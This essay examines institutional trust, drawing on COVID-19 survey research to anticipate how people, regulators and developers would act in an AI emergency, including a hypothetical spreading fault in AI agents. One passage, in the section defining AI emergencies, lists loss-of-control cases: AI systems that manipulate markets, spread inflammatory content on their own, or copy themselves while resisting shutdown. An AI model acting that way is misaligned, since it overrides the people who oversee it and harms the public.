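# Institutional trust and the response to a future AI emergency

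## What trust is and what an AI emergency would ask of it

Institutional trust is people's willingness to depend on an organisation, such as a health agency, a regulator or a company, whose conduct they cannot check for themselves. Few people can test a virus sample or inspect an AI model, so when an authority announces a danger, they must decide, often within days, whether to act on its word. Governments relied on this trust during the COVID-19 pandemic when they asked whole populations to stay at home, wear masks and accept new vaccines. Social scientists surveyed the public at the time, and their results are an unusually full record of what authorities can ask for and what happens when trust is low.

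An emergency involving an advanced AI system would bring similar requests, some to the public and others to AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable models. Whether people acted on them would depend in part on how much they already trusted those companies and the agencies that oversee them. The pandemic can guide expectations about this, although AI systems, unlike the virus, belong to companies that sell access to them.

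### Trust and its relatives

A widely used definition from management research, given by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. Vulnerability is central because a person who can verify every claim, or who stands to lose nothing, does not need to trust. Mayer and colleagues were describing one person trusting another at work, but the management scholar Sim Sitkin describes trust in institutions in much the same terms in *Why Institutional Trust Breaks Down and How to Rebuild It*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

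People extend trust on three grounds, which Mayer and colleagues call ability, benevolence and integrity. A person or institution can meet one of these without meeting the others. An honest official may misread the hazard, and a competent company may see it clearly but care more about its sales. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, found nearly the same grounds in research on technological risk: expertise, concern for the public, and openness. Scientists and doctors tend to score well on these, while industry and politicians score lower, especially on concern and honesty. This pattern matters for AI because the public can accept that a developer understands its product better than anyone and still doubt that it would admit a fault.

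Trust is also placed in a particular person or body to do a particular thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the usual formula, "A trusts B to do X", and a person may trust a developer to repair a fault but not to report one. Weinberg (2022), in *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic*, surveyed the same British adults in April 2020 and December 2021, and asked whom they had pictured while answering questions about Members of Parliament. Trust fell by 19 per cent among people who had pictured the Prime Minister and hardly changed among the only 63 who had pictured their local MP. A poll on "trust in AI" that doesn't specify who is to be trusted is therefore a weak guide to whether people would believe a particular regulator on a particular day.

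Weinberg's questionnaire also helps separate trust from related attitudes. Participants marked their agreement with 24 statements on a seven-point scale. One trust item was that MPs do their best to represent other people's interests, and one distrust item was that MPs happily make election promises and then forget them. A few items asked whether participants double-check what MPs say in case it is misleading. Weinberg calls this attitude mistrust, though "healthy caution" is a plainer name, since a cautious person can still believe a claim once it checks out. Over the twenty months, average trust fell by 13 per cent and distrust rose by 7 per cent, while caution barely changed. Weinberg takes the uneven movement as a sign that the attitudes are distinct. The steadiness of caution is better evidence for this than the changes in trust and distrust, which moved in opposite directions, as two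 ends of one scale would.

*Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust* (Chen et al., 2025), a review of studies from 1998 to 2024, also treats distrust as a separate attitude with its own emotions and behaviour. Distrust is the expectation that an institution will do harm or deceive. A person can also have no view, neither trusting nor distrusting, which is plausibly where most people stand towards a new AI agency they have never heard of.

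Credibility, the degree to which people believe a source's statements, is narrower than trust. Mayer and colleagues trace the idea to research on persuasion at Yale in the 1950s, in which Hovland, Janis and Kelley tied it to expertise and to the lack of a motive to lie. A warning depends on credibility more than on any other part of trust. Someone may dislike an AI company and doubt that it cares about anybody, but still believe it when it reports a fault it would have preferred to hide.

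These are all attitudes of the person deciding, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the institution, which has it if it is competent, well-meaning and honest. Extra trust can do harm when the institution does not merit it. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Devine, Gaskell and colleagues, 2021) reviews twelve early papers and describes trust as "double-edged", since too much of it may lead citizens to assume that a government has the situation under control when it does not. European Union countries with higher trust adopted restrictions later, and in a ten-country study people who trusted their government saw less risk in the virus. These correlations do not prove that trust caused the complacency, but they count against the assumption that more trust is always better.

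Behaviour is an unreliable sign of trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with those they do not trust when someone else would punish a betrayal, when little is at stake, or when the other side's interests align with their own. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports an experiment in which people worked with an AI system that made errors for a period. After the errors stopped, participants said they relied on the system as much as before, but their reported trust remained lower.

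### A verdict and a resource

Political scientists look at trust in government in two ways, and Weinberg found some support for each. Trust can be a judgment of performance, which rises or falls with what the authorities do. It can also be a resource the authorities draw on later, because people who trust them will accept burdens and risks at their request without demanding proof each time.

Weinberg found evidence for the verdict view by asking participants how satisfied they were with eight aspects of the British government's handling of the pandemic. Average satisfaction was about 42 per cent, and the less satisfied people were, the more trust they had lost. This link was at least as strong among people who had voted for the governing party as among everyone else, so partisanship does not explain it. But part of the loss may reflect the rally effect, the rise in trust in leaders that often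 follows the start of a crisis, because the first survey took place a week into the first lockdown. Part of the link might also arise because participants gave their ratings at the end of the period, when those who had lost trust in the government for another reason could have marked down its pandemic record as well. Weinberg also found evidence for the resource view, since people who had lost more trust were less likely to follow the rules on masks or to have had a vaccine.

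Together the two views form a loop in which good performance earns trust, trust brings compliance (people doing what an authority asks or orders), and compliance improves performance. An authority that enters an emergency with little trust may get poor results partly because people expected them and so complied less.

Trust is a scarce resource in the sense that institutions build it slowly, can lose it quickly, and rely on it whenever they make a demand. Each demand seems to put trust at risk without necessarily reducing it. Trust may rise if the measure later looks justified, but if it looks pointless or unfair, the authority has less trust to rely on next time. Devine and colleagues cite European evidence that trust in government rose after lockdowns, which were about as heavy a demand as a democracy makes in peacetime. However, a Dutch study that followed the same people over time attributed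 the rise to growing infections, not to the lockdown.

One institution's error may also lower trust in others. Dawson, Bista and Wilson (2025), in *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, ran three experiments with 2,951 participants, who read about a mainstream source of health information (the US Food and Drug Administration), an outlet opposed to the mainstream, and a neutral one. One of the three then made a serious error. Trust in that source fell, but trust in its rivals did not rise. In several cases, trust in all the sources fell. The researchers formed the idea of a general loss of trust only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in a new study. If it holds, a careless AI developer would reduce trust in its careful competitors, and perhaps in the regulator too.

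### How easily trust breaks

The belief that a single mishap can destroy trust built over years owes much to the psychologist Paul Slovic, who called this the asymmetry principle in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993). One reason for the asymmetry is that accidents and lies are definite events, whereas another safe day at a nuclear plant gives people nothing to report. Another is that people pay more attention to bad news and tend to find it more believable. Distrust can also reinforce itself, because wary people avoid the dealings that might change their minds.

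Slovic's evidence came from a study in which participants rated how 45 pieces of news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. In Eiser and White's re-analysis of the ratings, which ran from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and good news raised it by 3.07. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found a similar imbalance when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. In *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, Liang (2026) ran an experiment with 1,973 people in China. Some read a news story about a scrupulous street-food seller, some read one about a restaurant manager who kept using old cooking oil, and a control group read no story. Compared with the control group, trust was 0.43 standard deviations lower among those who read the bad story and 0.23 higher among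 those who read the good one. Liang measured interpersonal trust, the belief that most other people can be trusted, so the result supports the psychology behind Slovic's principle more than its application to agencies and companies.

Eiser and White think the principle is real but overstated. If a single failure were enough to destroy trust, they argue, trust would have disappeared long ago. They also suspected that nuclear power was an unrepresentative example, because many participants already disliked it and bad news merely confirmed their views. When White and Eiser attached the same twelve events to the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed more favorably, the imbalance reversed and good news changed trust more than bad news did. Responses to the Chernobyl accident also fit this account. Eiser and two colleagues had surveyed attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the accident.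 When they surveyed the same people again afterward, opinion had shifted only modestly against nuclear power, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) likewise reports that people's responses depended on their initial trust in an industry as well as on the kind of news.

Trust also depends on whether the news is about a single event or a standing policy, such as the careful selection and training of staff. In a further study, White and Eiser compared the two. A good policy raised trust in the managers of a nuclear plant by 1.69 points on a three-point range, twice the effect of a good event (0.83). A bad policy lowered trust by about as much (1.68). This suggests that institutions can gain more trust by announcing lasting policies than by relying on isolated good deeds.

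The asymmetry may be strongest in personal experience, though the evidence is thin. In *Vulnerability or resilience?*, Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023) had Chinese students play a game for money in which they could take a safe payment or rely on a partner to share a larger one. Students' willingness to take the risk fell by 1.32 points on a nine-point scale after a partner let them down, and rose by 0.40 after a partner treated them fairly. The difference was right at the usual threshold of statistical significance, and the students had begun above the middle of the scale, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise. Another group, who only read descriptions, reacted about equally to good and bad treatment. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Slovic and Liang, whose participants also only read.

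The imbalance can be explained without treating it as a bias. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* suggests that trusting people expect advice to be consistently close to the truth, so a single large error contradicts what they believe about the adviser. Distrustful people expect advice to be erratic, and erratic advisers are sometimes right, so one success is weak evidence to them. On this reading, the institutions that have promised the most reliability have the most to lose from a single failure, while those with a poor reputation need a long run of successes to repair it.

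A high level of trust is not necessarily stable. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each person's trust depends on their initial inclination, the trust of people around them and current controversies about AI. Controversies arise at some base rate and also depend on the memory of earlier ones and on past levels of trust. A shock dies away if the combined system's largest eigenvalue, roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows at each step, is smaller than one in size. That eigenvalue depends on how strongly the parts of the system react to one another, not on the initial level of trust, so a high-trust system can be less stable than a low-trust one. The model contains no data, and its linear form guarantees that stability does not depend on the level of trust, so it shows only that this is possible.

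### What would count as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is a fast-moving threat to public safety or national security in which an advanced AI system plays a central part. This definition adapts one in The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, but adds speed to exclude slow harms such as gradual job losses. The commentary divides such events into misuse, loss of human control and unforeseen incidents. Misuse covers the use of AI for widespread cyberattacks or work on biological weapons. Loss of control covers systems that manipulate financial markets, spread inflammatory content on their own, or copy themselves while resisting shutdown. Unforeseen incidents include failures that spread between connected systems.

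Rules for cyberattacks do not cover every AI emergency. Australia's rules define an incident by damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or data. A model that coaches someone through making a biological weapon may cause no such damage while working as designed.

The kinds of emergency also strain trust in different ways. After misuse, the developer is mainly a witness, and others have to trust it to share what it knows. A loss of control casts doubt on the developer's competence just when everyone needs its expertise. When a failure spreads between systems, perhaps nobody sees all of it, and an honest warning will involve a lot of guesswork.

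An invented case of this last kind makes the demands concrete. Suppose millions of people and firms use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as answering customers or ordering stock with little supervision. Agents from different developers routinely deal with one another. A fault appears in one developer's agents and begins to spread to the others. The developer finds it and reports it to the national regulator. The regulator briefly reviews the evidence and, though still uncertain, asks everyone to switch off their agents for three days while engineers prepare a repair.

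### Warning, compliance and coordination

The response to the agent fault involves three functions, and each depends on a different group of people believing one another. In the table, "coordination" means joint action by companies, agencies or governments, each of which acts only if it expects the others to act.

| Function | Who must believe whom | What they must believe | In the agent example |
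|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The regulator must believe the developer; the public must believe whichever of them speaks | The danger is real and the account of it is honest | The fault exists, is spreading and is serious enough to act on |
| Compliance | Users and firms must believe the authority that makes the request | The measure will help, the cost is fair and the restriction will end as promised | Switching off will stop the spread, and three days means three days |
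| Coordination | Developers must believe their rivals; governments must believe one another | The others will act too and will not exploit the pause | Competing developers will suspend their own agents and not court the stranded customers |

The functions depend on different grounds for trust. People will heed a warning if they think its source is competent and honest, even if they don't much like that source. Compliance requires more belief in the regulator's good will, since a shop that switches off its ordering system loses money at once and has to assume that the regulator weighed the loss. Compliance can also survive a shortage of trust better than the other functions, for the reasons Mayer and colleagues give. A legal penalty, or a user's own interest in avoiding the fault, may produce the same behaviour. Coordination depends less on what anyone thinks of the regulator than on what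 competitors expect of each other. Two companies that believe the warning may still keep their systems running because each fears that the other will.

A failure of trust at one step can also weaken the steps that follow. If the regulator doubts the developer's report and waits a day for confirmation, the public gets a later, vaguer warning, and foreign governments have less reason to ask anything of their own companies.

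### Where a pandemic is a poor guide

The party that first warns of an AI emergency may sell the product that causes it. Health agencies answered to politicians during COVID-19, but they earned nothing from the spread of the virus. A developer has a commercial reason to delay or soften a report, so the motive to lie that the Yale researchers described is obvious. The same commercial interest can also make a warning more credible. A company that tells customers to stop using its own agents stands to lose revenue, and listeners may trust the warning more for that reason. If the warning were about a competitor's agents, they would have reason to doubt the company's motives.

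A few companies can also carry out much of the response to an AI emergency. Pandemic compliance, by contrast, consisted of countless small acts, many of which officials could not see. The Strategist notes that the options in an AI emergency may include restricting access to a model, rolling back a service, isolating affected systems or acting through the companies that supply computing power. If the faulty agents all ran on their developers' own servers, a handful of engineers could stop most of them, and the public would have to tolerate the disruption. Stopping copies on users' own machines would still require the users' consent. The response would therefore depend less on mass compliance and more on coordination among a small number of firms, which makes general polls of public trust less useful for predicting how it would go.

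An AI emergency may leave less time to respond than the pandemic did, depending on the kind of emergency. Britain's Parliament passed its emergency coronavirus law in four sitting days, and cases of the Omicron variant were doubling every two to three days in December 2021. A fault in connected software could plausibly spread within hours, whereas an engineered disease would still spread at the pace of a disease. In the fast cases, an authority would have to rely on the trust it already had. Most pandemic research covers how trust changed over weeks and months.

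AI can also fill the channels that carry a warning with false messages. During the three-day shutdown, someone could use it to forge notices from the regulator, in any quantity and in every language, announcing that the danger had passed. Some people would believe the forgeries. Others might stop believing any notice, a general loss of trust that Dawson and colleagues saw in some of their experiments. Many would probably ask an AI system whether they really needed to switch off their AI agents, as they do with other questions.

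## What a lack of trust cost during the pandemic

Countries with less trust had more COVID-19 infections, and people who distrusted the authorities were less willing to be vaccinated. It is much harder to establish how many of those infections and refusals low trust caused. The largest estimates come from comparisons between countries, and the effects look smaller when researchers study individuals.

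### Comparing countries

A widely quoted estimate comes from *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), which compared 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021. Official case counts missed many infections, so the researchers used figures modelled from deaths, hospital admissions and reported cases. By these figures, there were 433 infections per 1,000 people worldwide, with national rates from 1 per 1,000 in China to 988 in Afghanistan.

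Some of that variation between countries had little to do with government action. Respiratory viruses, for instance, spread more easily in some climates and at some altitudes. The researchers estimated how infections varied with seasonality, the share of people living below 100 metres, national income, population density and likely past exposure to related coronaviruses. They then calculated what each country's infection rate would have been if it had matched the world average on all five. They adjusted the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, in a similar way, mainly for age.

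The researchers then tested the adjusted rates against 28 indicators, one at a time. With that many tests, some links will appear by chance, so they counted a result only if its p-value was below 0.0018 instead of the usual 0.05. The two best-known scores of pandemic preparedness, the Global Health Security Index and the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, predicted neither infections nor fatality, and nor did measures of health-care capacity. The designers of the two scores meant them to reveal gaps in a country's defences and never claimed that they would forecast results. Trust in government, interpersonal trust and low corruption were each associated with fewer infections, but trust in science was not. None of the first three was associated with fewer deaths per infection. This fits the idea that trust works through behaviour, since catching the virus depends partly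 on what people do, while surviving it depends heavily on age.

Bollyky and colleagues estimated how many infections would have been avoided if every country had been at least as trusting as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile. With that level of trust in government, there would have been 12.9 per cent fewer infections worldwide (uncertainty range 5.7 to 17.8 per cent). With that level of interpersonal trust, there would have been 40.3 per cent fewer (24.3 to 51.4 per cent). Based on the world total above, these reductions are roughly 56 and 175 infections per 1,000 people. They cannot be added together, because the analysis treated each kind of trust as if it were independent of the other.

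Both estimates hold only if the associations are causal, as the researchers state each time. The calculation fits a line relating trust to infections across countries, then uses it to estimate how many infections less trusting countries would have avoided with Danish levels of trust. That number is accurate only if raising trust, with nothing else changed, would have reduced infections by that much. Denmark also differs from most countries in its wealth, its equality and the honesty of its officials.

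Trust alone was also a poor predictor of how a country fared in the pandemic. Trust in government explained 7.4 per cent of the variation between countries, and interpersonal trust explained 16.5 per cent. Even with the five background factors included, 60.6 per cent remained unexplained.

### Comparing parts of one country

Before the pandemic, the United States ranked first of 195 countries for preparedness, but it recorded the most deaths. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023) compared the 50 states and Washington, DC, which share a federal government and had access to the same vaccines. Even after adjustment for age and existing illness, Arizona's death rate up to July 2022 was nearly four times Hawaii's.

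In the average state, about 40 per cent of people said that most others can be trusted. A state ten percentage points above that average had 12.9 per cent fewer deaths (range 4.6 to 20.4), which coincidentally matches the worldwide figure for trust in government. But a similar increase in schooling was associated with 14.3 per cent fewer deaths, and a similar increase in poverty with 23.3 per cent more. Poor states also tend to have less schooling, worse access to health care and, to a lesser extent, less trust. The researchers therefore advise treating these features as a "package of traits" rather than as separate causes. The same caution applies to their comparison of countries, where low interpersonal trust was closely correlated with inequality and corruption.

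*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Marziali, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for income, inequality, insurance, race and voting at the same time, to separate their effects from that of trust. Across 374 counties, more trusting places still had fewer deaths, but the difference was small. A county where everybody trusted other people would have had 0.25 fewer deaths per 1,000 residents than one where nobody did. The real effect may be larger, because the study had only about 29 respondents per county, spread over sixteen years, and such noisy averages tend to make a relationship look weaker than it is.

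### What individuals did

*Trust and vaccine hesitancy during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jennings, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) examined the link between trust and vaccine acceptance among individuals, using telephone interviews with nearly 120,000 people in 113 countries around the end of 2020. After adjustment for age, education, income and similar factors, about 54 per cent of people who did not trust their government at all said they would accept a free vaccine, compared with about 71 per cent of those who trusted it a lot. People with more trust were more willing to be vaccinated in 75 of the 105 countries with usable data. In 29 countries the link was too weak to distinguish from chance, including high-trust countries such as Norway and Sweden and low-trust ones such as Serbia.

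The same researchers then surveyed 9,421 people in seven countries to find out which kind of trust mattered. Trust in health institutions, meaning the national health service and the World Health Organization, was by far the best predictor of willingness. The odds of being willing were about 16 times higher among the most trusting than among the least trusting. For example, if 60 per cent of the least trusting were willing, about 96 per cent of the most trusting would be. Trust in parliament, parties and government also predicted willingness, with odds about four times higher, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for trust in health institutions. The two kinds of trust overlap, so politics may still matter by influencing how people view the health service.

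Interpersonal trust did not predict willingness to accept a vaccine, although it had produced the largest estimate in the comparison of countries. Perhaps it matters more for keeping one's distance than for accepting a vaccine. Or perhaps a country's level of interpersonal trust partly reflects equality and honest government, and these produced the effect attributed to trust. If so, the 40 per cent figure would be a poor guide to what more trust alone could achieve.

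Weinberg surveyed the same British adults repeatedly and linked lost trust to lower vaccination and mask wearing. This method comes closer than a one-off survey to showing whether people who lose trust then behave differently. Unvaccinated participants had lost almost twice as much trust in politicians as the others. But 90 per cent of participants had received at least one dose, and Weinberg warns that the rest were too few for firm conclusions. The evidence on masks comes from the days just after they became compulsory again in most indoor public places.

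*Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 67 such studies, with nearly 1.5 million observations. Political trust had an average correlation of 0.11 with compliance and 0.10 with vaccination, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a population trusted the government and half complied, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that 55.5 per cent of the trusting half complied, against 44.5 per cent of the rest. That gap is modest, but about as large as many that political scientists take seriously.

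Trust in government had a correlation of 0.12 with compliance but only 0.07 with vaccination. Trust in public health authorities had a correlation of 0.06 with compliance and 0.18 with vaccination. People seem to have listened to the specialists about a medical product and to the government about rules. A request to switch off AI agents would rest on a technical judgment and also impose a burden on everyone, so trust in a technical agency might not be enough to get people to comply. The correlation between trust and compliance was also much stronger in North America (0.34) than in Europe (0.15), and close to zero elsewhere, though none of the studies came from Africa.

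### Whether trust was the cause

Trust could be a result of how the pandemic went. Some of the trust surveys behind the comparison of 177 countries date from 2020 and 2021, when a government that had handled the virus badly might already have lost its public's confidence. EUROPP's *Measuring the impact of Covid-19 on levels of political trust* (2022) describes a risk that the pandemic pushed trust down further where it was already weak. *Trust as a catalyst*, a paper on compliance with health policy, argues that trust and successful policy reinforce each other. Marziali and colleagues avoid this problem because their interviews ended in 2018, but the link they found was small.

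Reverse causation is less of a concern in studies of individuals because, as Devine and colleagues point out, accepting a vaccine is not an obvious reason to start trusting the government. A greater concern is that a third factor could affect both trust and vaccination. Jennings and colleagues found that a general tendency to believe in conspiracies predicted vaccine refusal more strongly than any measure of political trust. When they accounted for this tendency and the various kinds of trust together, trust in health institutions was the only kind of trust that still predicted refusal. People who suspect the powerful of plotting will probably distrust the government and refuse its vaccine, and honesty from ministers may not change either.

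Almost all the evidence on individuals also relies on self-reported behaviour. In one Danish survey, described in the earlier review by Devine and colleagues, 30 per cent of respondents claimed to have isolated themselves for the entire epidemic. If people who trust the authorities are keener to appear obedient, surveys will exaggerate the effect of trust.

Bollyky and colleagues used smartphone data, rather than self-reports, to measure how far people cut back their movements. People in countries with less corruption cut back more, but the researchers report no such link for either kind of trust. They also found that countries with more trust vaccinated more people. But those countries already had fewer infections by October 2020, before vaccines were available, so vaccination cannot explain the early advantage. It may have come from masks, smaller gatherings or something else that phones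 do not record, or from a difference between countries that is unrelated to trust.

An experiment that changed people's trust and then measured their behaviour could settle the matter. Woelfert and Kunst (2020), in *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19*, tried this with 268 people in Britain during the first wave. Participants kept more distance as the weeks passed, whether or not they had received the treatment meant to raise their trust. People form trust over years, so a short treatment is a weak test, but the result does not support large effects.

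Low trust probably reduced vaccination and compliance to some extent, especially when people doubted the particular body making the request. The 12.9 per cent estimate is conceivable. The 40.3 per cent estimate is better read as the overall difference in outcomes between more and less trusting societies, which also reflects other ways those societies differ.

### When trusting people took less care

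In some places high trust seems to have made people less cautious. Wong and Jensen (2020), in *The paradox of trust*, followed social media and held online focus groups in Singapore between January and April 2020. Trust in the government was high, and officials were deliberately gloomy, an approach the researchers call "defensive pessimism". According to IPUR, a risk institute at the National University of Singapore, this was meant to raise public concern and prepare people for later restrictions. Even so, many people saw little danger and did not follow the government's measures closely. Wong and Jensen suggest that trust in a capable government may have been part of the reason.

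The study was preliminary and covered a single country, so it cannot show that less trusting Singaporeans would have been more careful. A later survey, *Exploring the Singapore general population's trust in COVID-19 information from different sources*, found that people with little trust in the authorities' ability to handle the pandemic were more likely to rate their risk of infection in the coming month as high. The estimate is very imprecise, with odds anywhere from about equal to 32 times higher. Trust had no consistent relationship with perceived risk across the studies that Devine and colleagues pooled, so Singapore may be an exception.

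Lalot, Abrams and colleagues (2022), in *Distrustful Complacency and the COVID‐19 Vaccine*, surveyed 9,695 people in Britain. The most reluctant to be vaccinated were those who neither trusted the government nor worried much about the virus. They were 10 to 22 per cent more hesitant than people who had either trust or worry, and 26 to 29 per cent more than people who had both. Frightened people will take precautions without much faith in the government, so trust matters most before the danger feels real, when it may lead people to take precautions without much fear. An early warning has to work at that same stage.

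A Chinese study, *Risk-driven or authority-based?*, found that perceived risk affected compliance less among people who trusted the government and experts. This could be because they followed the rules whether or not they were afraid, as the British results suggest. The paper instead interprets it as a paradox in which trust undermines caution.

The effect of trust also depends on what the trusted party asks for. Woelfert and Kunst compared 65 countries and found that those with more political trust practised less social distancing during the first wave. They also surveyed 301 people in Britain on 15 March 2020, eight days before the lockdown, and found no link between trust and distancing. The government was then only gently encouraging people to distance, so those who trusted it had little reason to stay at home. In Brazil, whose president was openly sceptical about vaccines, Jennings and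 colleagues found that people who trusted the government were less willing to be vaccinated. In the American studies that Devine and colleagues reviewed, people who trusted President Trump also complied less. Trust makes people more likely to act on a message, even a mistaken one. If a well-regarded AI developer played down a fault in its agents, people who trusted it would be more likely to keep them running.

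Interpersonal trust also has a risk, because sociable people meet more often. Marziali and colleagues cite studies in which trusting communities suffered more deaths, and one study in which such communities had their first outbreak sooner but then cooperated better to contain it.

### The agent fault with assumed numbers

Small differences in compliance can matter greatly when a threat spreads from one carrier to the next. The invented case of the faulty AI agents shows why. Every number in this first version is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic clear.

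Suppose that when all agents are running, each faulty agent passes the fault to three others. If a share *c* of agents is switched off, each passes it to only 3 × (1 − *c*). The fault dies out when that number is below one, which happens once more than 67 per cent of agents are off. Suppose also that 85 per cent of users who trust the regulator switch their agents off when asked, and 45 per cent of the rest do.

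If 60 per cent of users trust the regulator, total compliance is 0.60 × 85 + 0.40 × 45, or 69 per cent. Each faulty agent then affects 3 × 0.31 = 0.93 others, and the outbreak shrinks. If only 45 per cent trust the regulator, compliance is 63 per cent, each faulty agent affects 3 × 0.37 = 1.11 others, and the outbreak grows. After ten rounds of spread, the number of newly faulty agents per round would have gone from 1,000 to about 480 in the first case and 2,840 in the second. The outbreak grows if fewer than 54 per cent of users trust the regulator.

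This result depends heavily on the assumed gap in compliance of 40 percentage points between users who trust the regulator and those who don't. The pandemic figures suggest that the gap could be much smaller. Jennings and colleagues found a gap of 17 points in vaccine willingness between people with the most and the least trust in government, and the average correlation in the meta-analysis corresponds to a gap of about 11 points. The table holds compliance at 69 per cent when 60 per cent of users trust the regulator, and shows how compliance changes when trust falls to 45 per cent.

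| Gap in compliance between trusting and other users | Compliance after trust falls | Others affected by each faulty agent | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points (assumed) | 63% | 1.11 | Grows |
| 17 points (vaccine willingness) | 66.5% | 1.01 | Barely grows |
| 11 points (meta-analysis) | 67.4% | 0.98 | Slowly shrinks |

With the smaller gaps, the same loss of trust changes the outcome only because compliance began so close to the threshold. If it had begun at 80 per cent, even the 40-point gap would not have let the fault spread. The gap could still be large, depending on whom people are asked to trust. The assumed figures imply that the odds of switching off are about seven times higher for trusting users. This is between the seven-country survey's results for political and health institutions. But those results compare the two extremes of trust, so the gap between two broad groups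 would normally be smaller.

The model also assumes that agents deal with one another at random. In practice, firms that distrust the regulator may do business mainly with each other. In a group where only 45 per cent of agents are switched off, each faulty agent affects 1.65 others, so the fault could persist there even if national compliance looked sufficient. The model further assumes that everyone who complies switches off at once and stays off for as long as necessary. In a real shutdown, some people would switch off late and others would switch back on too early.

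Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. It leaves out legal penalties and gives every user equal influence, although a few developers could switch off most agents themselves. It also assumes a fixed gap between trusting and other users. The British research suggests that this gap would narrow if the fault began to frighten people, although the fault would already have spread further by then.

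## How health authorities lost trust

When the pandemic began, trust in government rose in almost every country that researchers studied. Authorities later lost some trust that they had only just gained, and they would probably have lost it even if they had made few mistakes.

### The rally of early 2020

Researchers first studied the rally effect in wars and terrorist attacks. George W. Bush's approval rating, for instance, rose from 51 to 86 per cent within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The pandemic produced smaller rises, and only a few studies measured them by surveying the same people before and after the virus arrived.

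In Germany the rise in trust lasted for most of a year. *From rally to reality* (Zoch and Wamsler, 2024) followed 6,501 people who rated nine institutions, from the federal government to the press, on a four-point scale. In the winter of 2020–21, average trust was 0.14 points above its pre-pandemic level, about a third of a standard deviation. It began to fall in February 2021 and by the following winter was 0.09 points below the pre-pandemic level, although people still trusted the government and parliament more than before the pandemic.

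In Italy, trust in political institutions rose early in the pandemic, but the rise was over by October 2020. Colloca, Roccato and Russo (2024) surveyed Italian adults seven times between June 2019 and October 2022 for *Rally 'round the flag effects are not for all*. By April 2020, trust in parties, parliament and local government had risen by 0.37 points on a ten-point scale among non-voters and people who had voted for non-populist parties, but not among populist voters. Trust in the European Union and the United Nations fell by 0.66 points over the same months. If an AI emergency had the same effect, it would strengthen national leaders and weaken the international bodies that might have to coordinate them.

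Trust in the British government's information about COVID-19 also fell quickly. The Reuters Institute found that 67 per cent of people considered it relatively trustworthy in April 2020, but only 44 per cent did in August. *New study sheds light on the complicated relationship between Trump support* (Dolan 2021) reports that in the United States, President Trump gained support among Republicans who were worried about the virus, but the effect reversed within months.

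*‘Rally round the flag’*, a study of Austria and France, explains that theory predicts a rise in trust during an international crisis whether or not the government's policies are wise, so such a rally does not show that the government is performing well. A fast AI emergency would be over before the rally faded, but the AI's developer might not benefit from it. Italians rallied only to the institutions that were managing the crisis, and people may see the company whose system caused the danger as part of the problem.

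### The reasons people gave

The best evidence on how much each cause mattered comes from a February 2022 survey of 4,208 US adults, reported in *Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19* (SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues, 2023). Each person answered questions about one agency: the national Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), their state health department or their local health department. People who had less than "a great deal" of trust in that agency's information about COVID-19 then rated a list of possible reasons. The table shows how many called each one a major reason.

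| Major reason for lower trust | CDC | State department | Local department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political influence on its advice | 74% | 72% | 70% |
| Too many conflicting recommendations | 73% | 61% | 58% |
| Private-sector influence on its advice | 60% | 53% | 48% |
| Not doing enough to stop the spread | 35% | 34% | 31% |

People who trusted the CDC a great deal cared more about its methods than its results. About 94 per cent of them gave its use of valid research as a major reason for their trust, while 49 per cent cited its success in controlling the virus.

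Stated reasons are only a rough guide to causes, because people who distrust an agency for some other reason may agree with whatever complaints a survey offers them. An Australian study, *COVID-19 Conspiracies, Trust in Authorities, and Duty to Comply with Social Distancing*, points to a different cause. It compared people's trust in government during the first eight months of the pandemic with their other opinions, and found that how effective they thought the government was predicted trust by far the most strongly. A difference of one standard deviation in perceived effectiveness went with a difference of 0.45 standard deviations in trust, compared with 0.17 for worry about lost freedom and 0.16 for a sense that the government was heavy-handed. But the model accounts for 74 per cent of the variation in trust, which is a lot for a survey, so perhaps "effective" and "trustworthy" partly expressed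 the same general opinion of the government.

### Reversed advice

In February 2020 the CDC advised masks only for the sick and the people caring for them. In April it recommended cloth masks for everyone. *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* examined roughly a thousand posts on the agency's Facebook page and found that 7 per cent were furious about the contradiction. One user had started wearing a mask precisely because the government called masks unnecessary. *Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic and Potential Harm* found that after the April change, tweets about masks were more positive than other pandemic tweets, but a smaller share expressed trust than before the change. People who post about masks are not a representative sample of the public, so neither study can show how much trust the agency lost.

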